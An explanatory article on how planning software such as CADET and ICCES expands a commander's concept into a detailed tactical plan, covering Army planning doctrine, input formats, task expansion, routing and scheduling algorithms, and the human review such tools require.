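# Software that turns a commander's concept into a tactical plan, and the human oversight it requires

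## What a military plan contains and how a staff makes one

A military plan sets out what each part of a force should do, where, when and with what supplies. In most armies, a commander decides roughly how an operation should go, and a headquarters staff turns that decision into tasks for units. Since the 1990s, researchers have built software to do part of the staff's work. These planning tools propose a plan, fill in its details or test it, and people decide what to do with the result. Most of these tools are for tactical plans, which cover a single battle or engagement over hours or days.

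Some newer tools also draft the commander's rough idea. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one of them, an experimental system called COA-GPT. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that AI leaves commanders and staffs with less information to assemble and more to judge. The manual process shows what assembling that information involves.

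### The seven steps

The US Army calls its procedure the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Its central term is the course of action (COA), one candidate way of carrying out a mission, which a commander compares with others before choosing. The US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission
2. Mission analysis
3. COA development
4. COA analysis
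5. COA comparison
6. COA approval
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition

Early papers on planning software cite an older manual, the US Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997). Its planning steps are the same as today's, except that the last had a shorter name, "orders production". The Army has since put the process into the field manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), as it announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. The older papers also sort a force's activities into "battlefield operating systems", whereas the Army now uses "warfighting functions", which include intelligence, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons) and sustainment (supply, repair and medical care).

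### A brigade attacks a bridge

In an invented example, a brigade of several thousand soldiers receives an order at 06:00 to seize a bridge at 06:00 the next day so that its division can cross the river. The brigade has three infantry battalions, an artillery battalion and support units. An enemy battalion defends, with one company at the bridge, another on a ridge above the main road and a tank company in reserve.

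On receiving the mission, the staff mainly works out how to divide the time available. The Army's rule leaves subordinate units at least two-thirds of that time for their own preparations, so the brigade has eight hours and must issue its order by 14:00. During mission analysis, the staff studies the order, the ground, the enemy and the state of its own units. The commander also states an intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and desired end state, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits events. Here the purpose is to give the division a crossing, so a battalion commander who knows the intent would look for a ford if the enemy blew up the bridge.

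The staff then develops several concepts. A concept outlines a course of action as a few main tasks, with their order and purpose. In one concept, two battalions go straight up the road. In a second, 1st Battalion attacks along the road to hold the enemy's attention while 2nd Battalion goes through the forest and takes the bridge from the side, with 3rd Battalion in reserve. In a third, the force takes the ridge first and then the bridge.

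Planners begin with the task that directly accomplishes the mission, assign forces to it first, and work backward to the tasks that prepare the way for it. They estimate the forces needed from historical ratios, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, though the US Army concedes that such comparisons are "subjective at best". Each concept must also be feasible with the available resources, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable (it solves the problem and is legal and ethical), distinguishable from the other concepts, and complete. The commander drops the road attack as unacceptable because the company on the ridge would fire down on both battalions.

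The staff records each remaining concept as a sketch and a statement. The sketch is an annotated map drawing with boundaries, objectives, routes of advance and symbols for units and known enemy positions. The statement is structured text that gives the mission, the intent, the tasks of subordinate units and the arrangements for fires and supply. The two overlap, but a staff needs both. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) notes that a reader cannot easily infer a task's purpose from the drawing. For example, an arrow through the forest shows where 2nd Battalion goes, but the reader needs the statement to learn why.

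COA analysis adds the detail. Its best-known method is wargaming, in which officers gather around a map and step through a concept against expected enemy actions. In an attack, the friendly side describes its action, the intelligence officer gives the enemy's reaction, and the friendly side responds with a counteraction. The session's leader then decides the outcome, often using a calculator that estimates relative strength and casualties, and otherwise relying on experience. One turn covers six to eight hours of a brigade's battle. The Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each later turn. Wargaming one turn for each of the two remaining concepts therefore takes two to three hours. Wargaming a full day, in three turns, for all three original concepts would have taken six to seven and a half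 hours, nearly all the time the brigade had.

A recorder enters the results in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods as columns and military functions as rows, showing who does what and when. A small one for the forest concept could look like this:

| | 04:00 to 06:00 | 06:00 to 08:00 | 08:00 to 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected enemy action** | Companies hold the bridge and the ridge | Artillery fires on 1st Battalion | Tank company counterattacks toward the bridge |
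| **Movement and maneuver** | 2nd Battalion drives 20 km through the forest | 1st Battalion attacks along the road; 2nd Battalion seizes the bridge | 1st Battalion clears the ridge; 2nd defends the bridge; 3rd blocks the tanks |
| **Fires** | Guns move within range of the ridge | Guns fire on the ridge, and on enemy artillery once it fires | Guns fire on the tanks' approach road |
| **Sustainment** | Fuel trucks follow 2nd Battalion | Trucks bring shells to the guns | Trucks bring ammunition to the bridge |

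A real matrix has many more rows, including separate ones for individual units, decision points and the weather. Each cell involves further tasks. To seize the bridge, for example, scouts have to find the guard posts, engineers have to check the spans for explosives, and ambulances have to wait within reach. The resulting detailed plan breaks the concept into tasks with assigned units, times, routes and supplies.

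The Army tells officers not to compare concepts until the step after the wargame, when they set the recorded strengths and weaknesses side by side. The commander approves the forest concept, perhaps with part of the ridge concept added. The staff then writes the order, which gives each battalion its tasks and the instructions it needs to work with the others.

### How big the job is

Rasch and colleagues describe brigade planning around 2002. Four or five officers, supported by a larger staff, worked in a tent stretched from the back of one or more trucks and drew unit symbols on acetate sheets over maps. The detailed work took them two to eight hours, and the plan could contain hundreds of tasks. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) give the same range of hours for a division, where three or four people work out the actions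 of 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. They say a concept typically has 2 to 20 main tasks. All these figures are round estimates from people who were building software to shorten the job, but the Army's own allowances for wargaming lead to similar totals.

Many units never carry out the full process. In *War-Gaming*, Schuler, an Army captain, calls COA analysis the least understood step and complains that units seldom practice it. The handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, drawing on Army trainers' observations, reports that units short of time often omit steps. A commander in a hurry may also order the staff to develop only one concept. This matters when developers report how much time a tool saves, because a unit without the tool may not wargame at all.

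### Why the details depend on one another

A planner cannot fill in the cells of a matrix one at a time. Suppose rain slows 2nd Battalion from 10 km an hour to 8, so that its 20 km through the forest take two and a half hours instead of two. It can leave at 03:30, but then its fuel trucks have to be ready earlier too, and they may meet the artillery on the same road. Or it can leave on time and arrive at 06:30, half an hour after 1st Battalion's attack has alerted the enemy. If the guns have only enough shells to fire on the ridge for two hours, they run out while 2nd Battalion is still fighting for the bridge. And if the enemy tanks reach the bridge first, 2nd Battalion has to attack them instead of defending it, which takes different weapons, more ammunition and probably the reserve.

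Kott and colleagues describe the same dependence in general terms. Arriving minutes before or after the enemy can change what a unit has to do. A unit may need a longer route to avoid detection, which changes its timing, fuel needs and tasks along the way. Movement and combat use up people, vehicles and supplies, which limits what the unit can do next. An opponent strengthens all of these dependencies. They conclude that a tool that only finds routes or only makes schedules covers too little of the problem to be of much use.

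*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) lists common errors human staffs make with these links: they leave resources unused, promise support from units that are out of range, or commit more than they have. Range is easy to misjudge in an attack because supply trucks have farther to drive as the fighting units advance, until the supply base has to move forward. Similarly, officers who wanted drones to watch a target constantly tended to discount the time needed for refueling and maintenance. If a drone can watch for one hour and then needs two for flight and servicing, constant coverage takes three drones.

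### What the plan is for

According to Kott and colleagues, the analysis is meant to find out whether a concept is feasible and how likely it is to succeed against a particular enemy course of action. They do not treat the finished matrix as a timetable for the battle, although it gives clock times and names units. The analysis also identifies the points at which units must act together. The artillery commander in the example needs to know when 1st Battalion will start up the ridge, so that the guns can shift their fire in time.

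When software checks a plan, "feasible" means only that the plan breaks none of the time, resource and movement limits the software represents. The plan may still fail because the enemy acts differently than it assumed, or because the software omits a limit, such as the exhaustion of drivers who have been awake for 30 hours.

US Army doctrine assumes that events will depart from the plan. *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process*, a 2019 Army manual, describes a good plan as one that "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events". Staffs therefore mark decision points, the places and times at which they expect the commander to face a key choice. In the example, if the tank company moves before 08:00, the commander must decide whether to send 3rd Battalion early. The Army suggests that staffs spend only a third of their time on the base plan and the rest on alternatives and follow-on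 operations. A tool that produces one very good base plan does only the smaller part of this work, though it may free up time for the rest.

The same 2019 manual describes planning as a continuum from conceptual to detailed, with the commander concentrating on the conceptual end. The earliest tool with fully public methods and tests does detailed planning.

### CADET

Carnegie Group, a company, began developing that tool, CADET, in 1996 with money from a federal program for research by small businesses. The Army's communications and electronics command sponsored the work. Two Army battle laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later supported it, and DARPA used CADET in a program called Command Post of the Future. Kott and colleagues spell out the name as Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, while Ground and colleagues use "Display" in place of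 "Development" for the same system. Both papers are dated 2016 but describe work from the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Ground paper is nearly identical to an earlier conference paper by Ground, Kott and Budd, *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*.

CADET takes over the fourth step of the process, course of action (COA) analysis, which its developers considered the most time-consuming. A planner enters a concept equivalent to a sketch and statement, and the program returns a detailed plan of up to about 500 actions for the staff to review and edit.

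### Planning tools, targeting software and autonomous weapons

A planning tool produces a proposal for what units should do, and does not fire or steer weapons. Targeting software searches sensor data and intelligence records and nominates vehicles, buildings or people for attack. An autonomous weapon, in common usage, is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. In the bridge example, a program that wrote the matrix would be a planning tool, a program that picked out the enemy's guns in drone video would be targeting software, and a drone that searched for the guns and attacked them on its own would be an autonomous weapon.

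One of CADET's published examples is hard to classify as either planning or targeting. It concerns a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves through another's defensive positions to attack the enemy beyond. Both units are vulnerable to artillery during the passage, so CADET searches for enemy artillery within range and assumes that it will fire. It then adds tasks to locate the guns and to fire back at them (counter-battery fire), and assigns both to suitable friendly units. Kott and colleagues want these fires ready so that the commander can respond within seconds.

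In that entry, the program has chosen an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it, which is very close to nominating a target. No gun fires because of the entry alone. The enemy must shoot first, someone must find the enemy's guns, and officers are supposed to review the plan before it becomes an order. The US Army also expects staffs to use a manual wargame to identify or confirm "high-payoff targets", those whose loss would contribute most to the success of the friendly plan, and to set guidance for attacking them. Any tool that takes over the wargame will probably take over some of that work. An officer who examines the counter-battery entry and agrees with it has made a decision about a target, but if the staff skims 500 entries and sends them out as orders, it is possible that no officer has made a decision about the targets they contain.

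## Putting a commander's concept into a form software can use

An officer who hears "attack up the road" already knows what an attack involves, which road the commander means and roughly who is in the way. A program has to be given all of this. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for a newer planning tool, lists what planning must start from: the environment, objectives, constraints, resources, the enemy's capabilities, the terrain and the forces available. CADET gets its general information about attacks from a knowledge base, which stores rules, tables and formulas about tasks, units and terrain, and gets the details of the particular attack from the planner's input.

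### CADET's four kinds of input

Kott and colleagues outline that input, with sample lines and the typical number of entries of each kind. "Blue" is the friendly side and "Red" the enemy. Control measures are the lines and areas that a staff draws on a map to organize an operation, such as boundaries and objectives.

| Kind of input | Typical number | Published examples, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 to 50 | A Blue infantry battalion at full strength (1.00); a Red tank company at 0.80; a starting position for each |
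| Control measures and terrain | 50 to 500 | An objective area called Sword, with its boundary points; a corridor that vehicles can cross easily |
| Activities | 2 to 20 | Seize Sword, with a list of battalions that could do it; attack the tank company, with the intent "attrit" (wear down) |
| Temporal constraints | 2 to 20 | The seizure ends between zero and two hours before the attack starts |

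A whole input therefore has roughly 59 to 590 entries, and about 85% of them describe ground and control measures. Only 4 to 40 entries describe the concept itself, which consists of the activities and their order. Some of those activities are the enemy's, because the staff has to enter what it expects Red to do. The planner can also list several battalions for the seizure and let the program pick one.

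A temporal constraint is an inequality. If the seizure ends at time E and the attack starts at time S, the example in the table requires 0 ≤ S − E ≤ 120 minutes. For a seizure that ends at 07:00, the attack must start between 07:00 and 09:00. A commander would probably just say "then attack", so someone would have to add the two-hour limit.

### Translating one sentence

Kott and colleagues illustrate a concept with a sentence that begins "Task Force Arrow attacks along axis Bull" and then states the aim, "to complete the destruction of the 2nd Red Battalion". A task force is a temporary grouping of units, and an axis is a general route of advance. The table below shows the sentence in CADET's style. Most entries in CADET have further attributes, which take default values unless the planner sets them. The paper does not list the defaults, so all the values in the last column are invented,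 including those marked as defaults.

| Entry | Taken from the sentence | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: TF-Arrow | Name, Blue side | Tanks, battalion size, starting position; strength 1.00 (default) |
| Unit: Red-Bn-2 | Name, Red side, battalion size | Infantry, starting position; strength 1.00 (default) |
| Control measure: Bull | Name, axis of advance | Points along the route; ease of movement "high" (default) |
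| Activity: Attack-1 | TF-Arrow attacks Red-Bn-2 along Bull | Intent "attrit" |
| Temporal constraint | Nothing | Attack-1 starts zero to two hours after the previous task ends |

The default that puts Red-Bn-2 at full strength is wrong, because to "complete" the destruction of a battalion means that someone has already destroyed part of it. If its true strength is 0.40, CADET's published loss formula would put the attacker's casualties about 45% too high, and the staff might send more troops than the job needs. The planner can correct the number, but the table has no place for the history behind it, such as which unit did the earlier damage and whether that unit is still in contact with the enemy.

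"Destruction" has also become "attrit", the only value the published sample shows for an attack. Wearing a battalion down is a weaker aim than destroying it. Even with a "destroy" value, the program would need a figure for how much loss counts as destruction.

The original sentence also gives no reason for destroying the battalion, so neither the program nor Task Force Arrow's commander can determine whether driving it away would work just as well.

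CADET makes some use of purpose. When an advancing unit meets an enemy, the program plans one response if the unit is going to seize an objective and another if the advance is a feint, a mock attack meant to mislead. In the rule for laying a minefield with artillery, the intent determines the density of the mines, which in turn determines the number of shells and the firing time. In both cases, the purpose selects or adjusts a stored procedure. None of the published procedures tests whether the finished plan would achieve the purpose.

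### How ICCES turned a drawing into data

Typing 590 entries by hand is tedious. In fiscal year 2000, an Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth joined CADET to three input tools from other developers and had eight officers try the combined system, called the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES). Rasch and colleagues describe this chain of tools.

The officers first drew their concept in COA Creator, a sketching program from Northwestern University. It looked much like ordinary drawing software, but it stored each symbol, such as an arrow, as a record with a meaning that another program could use. Officers pressed a button to choose what they were about to draw, so the software did not have to recognize their drawing. They could also pause to talk to a colleague without the program treating the symbol as finished.

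*Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams* (Forbus, Usher and Chapman, 2003) explains the method through a later version, nuSketch Battlespace. Each symbol has "ink", the strokes on the screen, and "content", the thing in the knowledge base that the strokes stand for. The user specifies a friendly unit symbol by choosing one of 14 unit types, one of 7 sizes and one of 3 strength markings, and so looks through 24 options rather than 294 separate symbols.

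How much of a drawn symbol's shape and size matters depends on what it represents. For a unit, only the symbol's center matters, because the size of the drawing doesn't indicate the size of the unit. A route's width matters as well as its line, often because the width marks where friendly artillery must not fire.

Officers wrote the statement with the second ICCES tool, from the company Alphatech. They built English sentences, and the tool filled in the units and tasks that it could take from the sketch. In one published sample, a mechanized infantry task force attacks to destroy an enemy unit, in order to prevent that unit and another from going on the offensive. This is more complete than the sentence about Task Force Arrow because it gives the reason for destroying the enemy unit.

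A third program, the Fusion Engine from the company Teknowledge, merged the sketch and the statement into one file and removed inconsistencies between them. A translator then converted the file into the format CADET needed. Rasch and colleagues do not explain how the engine settled a conflict. If the sketch shows 2nd Battalion going through the forest but the statement assigns that route to 3rd Battalion, software can detect the mismatch but cannot tell from the two files which battalion the commander meant. If it always followed the sketch, CADET might produce a feasible plan that sends the wrong battalion through the forest, so it would be safer for the software to stop and ask which is correct.

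### Why the sketch needs a statement

ICCES needed a statement tool as well as a sketch tool because a drawing rarely shows purpose and timing is hard to draw. The position of a symbol can also be misleading. Forbus and colleagues found that officers often drew the symbol for "defend" around the place they wanted to defend, but many did not. Their software therefore infers nothing from the symbol's position, and the user has to name the unit, the location and the object of the task separately.

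A statement without a sketch would be just as impractical. It would take pages to describe a winding forest track precisely enough for software to calculate a route, but an officer can draw the track in seconds.

### Tasks and purposes

The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Warfighting* divides every mission into a task, which is the action a unit takes, sometimes with a time and place, and an intent, which is the reason for that action. The manual ranks the intent higher because events can make a task obsolete while the reason still holds. It recommends joining the two with the words "in order to", as in controlling a bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river.

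In the invented case from the previous section, 2nd Battalion seizes a bridge so that its division can cross. The task is nearly the same as in the Marine example, but the purpose is different. If the bridge collapsed, that would achieve the Marines' purpose but prevent the brigade from achieving its own.

nuSketch Battlespace has a template for recording purposes, with four slots: a verb ("enable", "prevent" or "maintain"), an actor, an operation and an object. After long consultation with officers, Forbus and colleagues found that the template could express a surprisingly wide range of intents. The brigade's purpose would be "enable – division – crossing – bridge".

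### A plan that completes every task and still fails

Suppose the brigade's staff enters the forest concept into a tool like CADET as three tasks. The 2nd Battalion seizes the area around the bridge, the 1st attacks the company on the ridge, and the 3rd blocks the enemy's tanks. The tool finds artillery within range to support the seizure and schedules 20 minutes of fire on the company at the bridge. The plan stays within the limits on time, movement and ammunition.

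As planned, the defenders then withdraw, 2nd Battalion holds the area by 08:00, the ridge falls, and the tanks get no farther than 3rd Battalion. But the shells have also brought down the middle of the bridge, so the division cannot cross.

The staff could most simply have prevented this by adding a control measure, an area around the bridge into which nobody may fire. That works if the tool's scheduling rules respect such areas. The staff could also have entered the division's crossing as a fourth task that starts after the seizure and requires a bridge that can carry tanks. The tool would then need to calculate the damage 20 minutes of shelling does to a bridge. CADET's published formulas estimate losses of soldiers and weapons and the use of fuel and ammunition, but none of the examples covers damage to a structure.

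Entering the purpose alone, as "enable – division – crossing – bridge", would not have changed the plan unless a stored rule connected crossing with an intact bridge, but an officer who read that line beside an entry for artillery fire on the bridge would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. *Analogical Learning in Tactical Decision Games* (2021) describes nuSketch Battlespace as also accepting the conditions that make a task possible and the reasons for choosing it. Newer software does not always accept such information. *COA-GPT* (2024) has a language model propose concepts, and its published template gives each unit a position and a command but has no field for the purpose of the unit's task.

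All of these inputs depend on someone thinking of the danger beforehand. The no-fire area keeps friendly guns from hitting the bridge, but it is of no use if the enemy blows the bridge up. A battalion commander who knows the intent can then look for a ford, but CADET does not invent a new way to fight the battle. Kott and Ownby (2015) acknowledge in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that CADET "merely fills in the details" of an outline a human has made.

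CADET does not reason explicitly about deception. For example, the enemy might leave a bridge lightly defended, planning to destroy it once half the brigade has crossed. An officer has to suspect this and enter the demolition as an expected enemy action before CADET will take it into account.

Extra fields also cannot repair an intent that the commander has not thought through. Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* argues that good commanders routinely produce schemes of maneuver and fire plans but find intent harder to put into words and have no set method for doing so. Marine Corps Association's *commanders intent defined* reports that two people very rarely agree on what commander's intent is. So an officer in a hurry may fill in the template as "enable – 2nd Battalion – controlling – bridge". This only repeats the task, but the software will accept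 it because every slot contains a permitted value. CADET's own sample has a similar weakness, since "attrit" gives the attack's intended effect on the enemy but not the reason for it.

### What structured entry costs, and what free text costs

Kott and colleagues report that a plan made with CADET took about 0.4 person-hours, or 24 minutes. They left out the time needed to enter the sketch and statement because they assumed that, in a realistic setting, the staff would receive both in digital form. But a PowerPoint slide is also digital, and Rasch and colleagues point out that later programs cannot reuse it because it carries no meaning for them. The assumption holds only if someone has already drawn the concept in a tool like COA Creator, and that person's time counts too. If two officers spent half an hour on it, the total would rise to 1.4 person-hours.

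Rasch and colleagues write that capturing the concept digitally may take as long as doing it by hand, and that the time savings come in the later steps. Forbus and colleagues cite Rasch and colleagues' report for the claim that ICCES let officers generate courses of action three to five times faster than by hand, but the report doesn't contain that figure.

The officers who used ICCES disliked entering a concept in two steps and asked for a single tool. With the statement tool, they kept looking for one simple way to write a sentence and avoided its more flexible options. This makes it harder to capture intent by adding fields, because busy users will probably leave the optional ones at their defaults. The officers also wanted changes in the finished matrix to carry back into the sketch and statement. ICCES could not do this, so an edited plan might no longer match the concept on file.

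Free text is much quicker to write, but it can be ambiguous. "1st Battalion attacks the company on the ridge with artillery" could mean that the battalion uses artillery or that the company has some. "2nd Battalion seizes the bridge after 1st Battalion attacks" could mean after the attack starts, at 06:00, or after it ends, at 08:00. On the second reading, 2nd Battalion waits in the forest for two hours while the enemy's tanks come closer. A human planner would ask which meaning was intended. A language model can process such sentences directly, but it still has to prompt for clarification or use one of the meanings.

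CADET's format prevents the confusion over "after" because a constraint has to name the start or the end of each activity. But this also means the planner must sometimes specify more exact timing than the commander had in mind. For example, the commander may want 2nd Battalion to move once the enemy company on the ridge has turned toward the road, whenever that happens. The timeline in nuSketch Battlespace cannot express this, because it links friendly tasks only to other friendly tasks or to the clock. The planner has to guess how many minutes the enemy will take to react and enter that number.

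## Expanding the concept into scheduled and located tasks

CADET must expand the 2 to 20 broad tasks in a planner's concept into as many as 500 smaller ones, each with a unit, a time and a place. Computer scientists usually divide such work between the fields of planning, which chooses the actions, and scheduling, which assigns times and resources to them. In *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, Smith, Frank and Jónsson write that a scheduler faces a small, fixed set of choices, whereas in planning one choice leads to others that interact in complex ways. They argue that many practical problems fall between the two fields. Their example is a spacecraft that has limited fuel and needs up to 30 minutes to turn toward each new target, so the choice of observations and the timetable affect each other.

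The routes, arrival times and supplies in a brigade's attack all depend on one another, so CADET alternates between a little planning and a little scheduling. Kott and colleagues call this interleaving, and took the idea from earlier work on software for engineering design.

### The main loop

Kott and colleagues publish the algorithm as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. In simplified form, CADET repeats five steps until every task has a unit and a time:

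1. Pick the task with the tightest time limits or the highest priority.
2. If the task is too broad to carry out directly, add the smaller tasks it requires, using a stored rule. Choose a route for any movement.
3. Update the possible start and end times of all the tasks linked to it.
4. Assign a suitable unit that is free, at the earliest time that fits.
5. Record the fuel and ammunition the unit will use and the losses it will take.

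Step 1 matters because tasks compete for the same units. Suppose one artillery battalion has two jobs of an hour each. It can start firing on the ridge at any time from 2:00 to 4:00, but it must start firing on the bridge guards between 2:00 and 2:15. If the program schedules the ridge first, at the earliest time, the battalion is busy until 3:00 and is too late to fire on the guards. Scheduling the guards first leaves time for both jobs, since the battalion can start on the ridge at 3:00.

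As published, this step goes through the list of tasks and replaces its current choice whenever the next task has tighter time limits or a higher priority. If one task has tighter limits and the other has higher priority, the program selects whichever comes later in the list. Between tasks of equal priority, it selects the one with the later deadline, although the text describes an "earliest-first" rule. This may be a misprint, and the program that ran may have differed from the outline.

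CADET expands the concept in batches, scheduling tasks as it adds them. The pseudocode sets a target of 10 new tasks per batch but checks the count only before each expansion. If a batch has 9 tasks and the next expansion adds 8, it ends with 17. This probably explains why Kott and colleagues give a typical batch as 10 to 20 tasks. They put that at about 5% of the finished plan, so a plan takes about 20 batches.

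They found that both very large and very small batches tended to produce worse plans, though they give no measurements. With a very large batch, the program has to choose tasks for late in the battle before arrival times have been worked out. It might assign a battalion to defend a bridge that the enemy's tanks reach first on the final timetable. With a batch of 10 to 20, the units' positions and remaining fuel are already available from earlier batches, and the program fixes little of the later plan in advance. Very small batches probably produce worse plans because the program gives the guns to one task before it has generated the neighboring tasks that need them more.

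Users could also stop the program after each batch, inspect the partial plan and change it. They typically did this only a few times before they trusted the program and let it run to the end, which took about 20 seconds on a laptop of the time.

### Stored rules for each kind of task

Step 2 uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks high-level tasks into progressively simpler ones until only directly executable actions remain (*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, 2026). The rule for breaking up a task is called a method. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines a method formally as a pair, m = (c, tn), where c is the name of a broad task and tn is the network of smaller tasks that replaces it. For example, c could be "seize a crossroads" and tn could contain "drive to the crossroads", "attack the guards" and "search the buildings", in that order.

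CADET's knowledge base stores its rules by class of task, such as "attack" or "advance". The classes form a hierarchy in which a narrow class can reuse the procedures of a broader one. Ground and colleagues see this as an efficient way to represent differences between the armies of a coalition.

The most fully documented class is for laying a minefield with artillery shells that scatter mines. Its procedures cover:

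- the task's priority
- the smaller tasks it requires
- the units that could do it
- the place from which to fire, which is the nearest point within range
- the route to that place
- the firing time
- the ammunition and fuel used
- the expected losses

Most of these procedures are short. For example, the firing time is the number of shells divided by the number the unit can fire per minute. In an invented example, a minefield has 6 aiming points and needs 24 shells for each, or 144 in total. Six howitzers that each fire 4 shells a minute fire 24 a minute together, so they take 6 minutes. If the unit has lost two howitzers by then, the firing takes 9 minutes, and every task that waits for the minefield starts 3 minutes later.

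Short rules can still be wrong. The description of the minefield class calls for a resupply task if the guns need more ammunition. The pseudocode orders a full resupply if both ammunition and fuel are low, and a refuel if only fuel is low. If only ammunition is low, it does nothing, so the program could send guns with full tanks and too few shells. The description also gives a minefield high priority if it supports the main attack, whereas the pseudocode gives it high priority if the guns belong to the division, and otherwise only medium priority even if it supports the main attack. An officer reading the finished plan would have difficulty tracing a badly timed minefield to either of these rules.

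### How the "advance" procedure works

A more complicated procedure handles advances, because what a unit has to do on the way depends on what it meets. The program divides the route into segments and projects the state of the battlefield at the time the unit is due to start. For each segment, it then works out what kind of activity the unit needs. If the activity is the same as on the previous segment, the program extends the existing task. Otherwise it creates a new one. Here is an invented route with six segments:

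| Segment | Expected on the segment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear track | New task: move |
| 2 | Clear track | Extends the move |
| 3 | Felled trees across the track | New task: clear the obstacle |
| 4 | Clear track | New task: move |
| 5 | Enemy outpost | New task: attack |
| 6 | Clear track | New task: move |

The six segments give five tasks. After each segment, the program updates its projection and adds any resupply the unit needs. For example, the attack on segment 5 uses ammunition, so the unit may need more shells before segment 6. The attack is a broad task that CADET can expand in a later batch.

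The procedure puts the tasks in order but does not give them exact times. Each new task must start within two hours after the previous one ends. With four gaps between five tasks, these limits alone would allow the battalion to stand still for a total of eight hours. This normally doesn't happen, because the scheduler later looks for the earliest free time.

Some rules depend on the strength of the enemy the unit meets. In a movement to contact, a small security force goes ahead to find the enemy, a larger security force follows and the main body comes last. Ground and colleagues write that if the small force meets an enemy strong enough to justify an attack by the main body, CADET has the small force open fire, find a route for the larger security force and secure the flank on the opposite side. The small force also identifies possible routes for the main body for the commander to consider.

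Each class has one expansion procedure, which contains all the alternatives. The developers chose this design because there were few alternatives and they wanted to avoid search. They could instead have stored the alternatives as separate rules and had the program search for the combination that worked best later in the battle.

Writing these procedures took more work than any other part of building the knowledge base. A point-and-click tool let officers without programming skills add potentially most of the task classes they would need. Smith and colleagues write that the general weakness of the method is that someone has to anticipate every kind of task and every useful way to do it. The planner cannot handle a task that nobody anticipated, even if the units have all the skills it requires. They nevertheless found that virtually all planning systems built for practical use relied on task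 networks.

### Choosing a route

CADET plans movement using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight through a network. The network is made up of terrain segments that vehicles can cross, and each segment's weight can represent travel time, exposure to the enemy or a mixture.

Suppose a battalion has to drive from its assembly area to a crossroads. It can go through a village or along the edge of a forest:

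| Segment | Driving time (minutes) | Time in enemy view (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly area to village | 20 | 10 |
| Assembly area to forest edge | 30 | 0 |
| Village to forest edge | 15 | 15 |
| Village to crossroads | 40 | 30 |
| Forest edge to crossroads | 60 | 5 |

Dijkstra's algorithm records the best route found so far to each place. At each step it takes the unprocessed place with the best route and checks whether going through it gives a better route to any of its neighbors.

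Driving to the village takes 20 minutes and driving to the forest edge takes 30. The algorithm processes the village first. Through the village, the crossroads can be reached in 20 + 40 = 60 minutes and the forest edge in 35, which is slower than the 30 already found. The algorithm processes the forest edge next, but reaching the crossroads that way would take 90 minutes in total. The quickest route therefore goes through the village and takes 60 minutes.

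To minimize time in enemy view, the algorithm first selects the forest edge, which the battalion can reach unseen, over the village, which would expose it for 10 minutes. Continuing from the forest edge to the crossroads brings total exposure to 5 minutes. This is still less than the 10 minutes for the village, so the algorithm selects the crossroads next and the search ends. The best-concealed route therefore follows the forest and takes 90 minutes, 5 of them in view. The village route is 30 minutes faster but exposes the battalion for 40 minutes.

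To combine the two aims, a planner can add the driving time to the exposed time multiplied by a weight w, then choose the route with the lowest total. The total is 60 + 40w for the village route and 90 + 5w for the forest route. At w = 0.5 the village route has the lower total, 80 against 92.5. At w = 1 the forest route does, 95 against 100. The totals are equal at about w = 0.86. The minefield class favors routes with low threat and easy terrain, but Kott and colleagues do not publish the weights. A small change in a weight can put several hundred soldiers on a different road, and an officer who sees only the chosen route will not know how close the totals were.

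CADET calculates the route during expansion, from a projection of the battlefield at the task's earliest start time. If the scheduler later delays the movement by two hours, enemy units may have moved to where they can see the route. The pseudocode has no step for recalculating the route after a delay.

### Narrowing the time windows

Before it fixes any times, CADET stores ranges of possible start and end times for each task, along with a minimum and maximum duration. Whenever a constraint links two tasks, the program removes the times that the constraint makes impossible, a process called constraint propagation.

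Kott and colleagues give the example of a constraint that SEIZE must start 30 minutes to 2 hours before SECURE. Seizing a place means taking it by force, and securing it means protecting it from the enemy afterward. Suppose the place is the crossroads and both tasks may start between H+2:00 and H+4:00, where H is the hour the operation begins.

The program starts from SEIZE. If SEIZE starts between 2:00 and 4:00, SECURE has to start between 2:00 + 0:30 = 2:30 and 4:00 + 2:00 = 6:00. SECURE's own window is 2:00 to 4:00, and the overlap is 2:30 to 4:00.

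It then works back from SECURE. If SECURE starts between 2:30 and 4:00, SEIZE has to start between 2:30 − 2:00 = 0:30 and 4:00 − 0:30 = 3:30. The overlap with SEIZE's window of 2:00 to 4:00 is 2:00 to 3:30.

| Task | Start window before | Start window after |
|---|---|---|
| SEIZE | 2:00 to 4:00 | 2:00 to 3:30 |
| SECURE | 2:00 to 4:00 | 2:30 to 4:00 |

The program has not set any times yet, but it has ruled out starting SEIZE after 3:30. If other tasks depend on SEIZE or SECURE, the program narrows their windows next, so one constraint can affect much of the plan.

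Suppose the battalion cannot leave its assembly area before H+2:15. If it goes through the village, it reaches the crossroads at 3:15, and SECURE can start between 3:45 and 4:00. If it goes along the forest, it arrives at 3:45, and SECURE would have to start between 4:15 and 5:45. The window for SECURE closes at 4:00, so the forest route leaves no valid start time. Smith and colleagues describe an empty window as the usual sign that a set of choices has broken a time limit.

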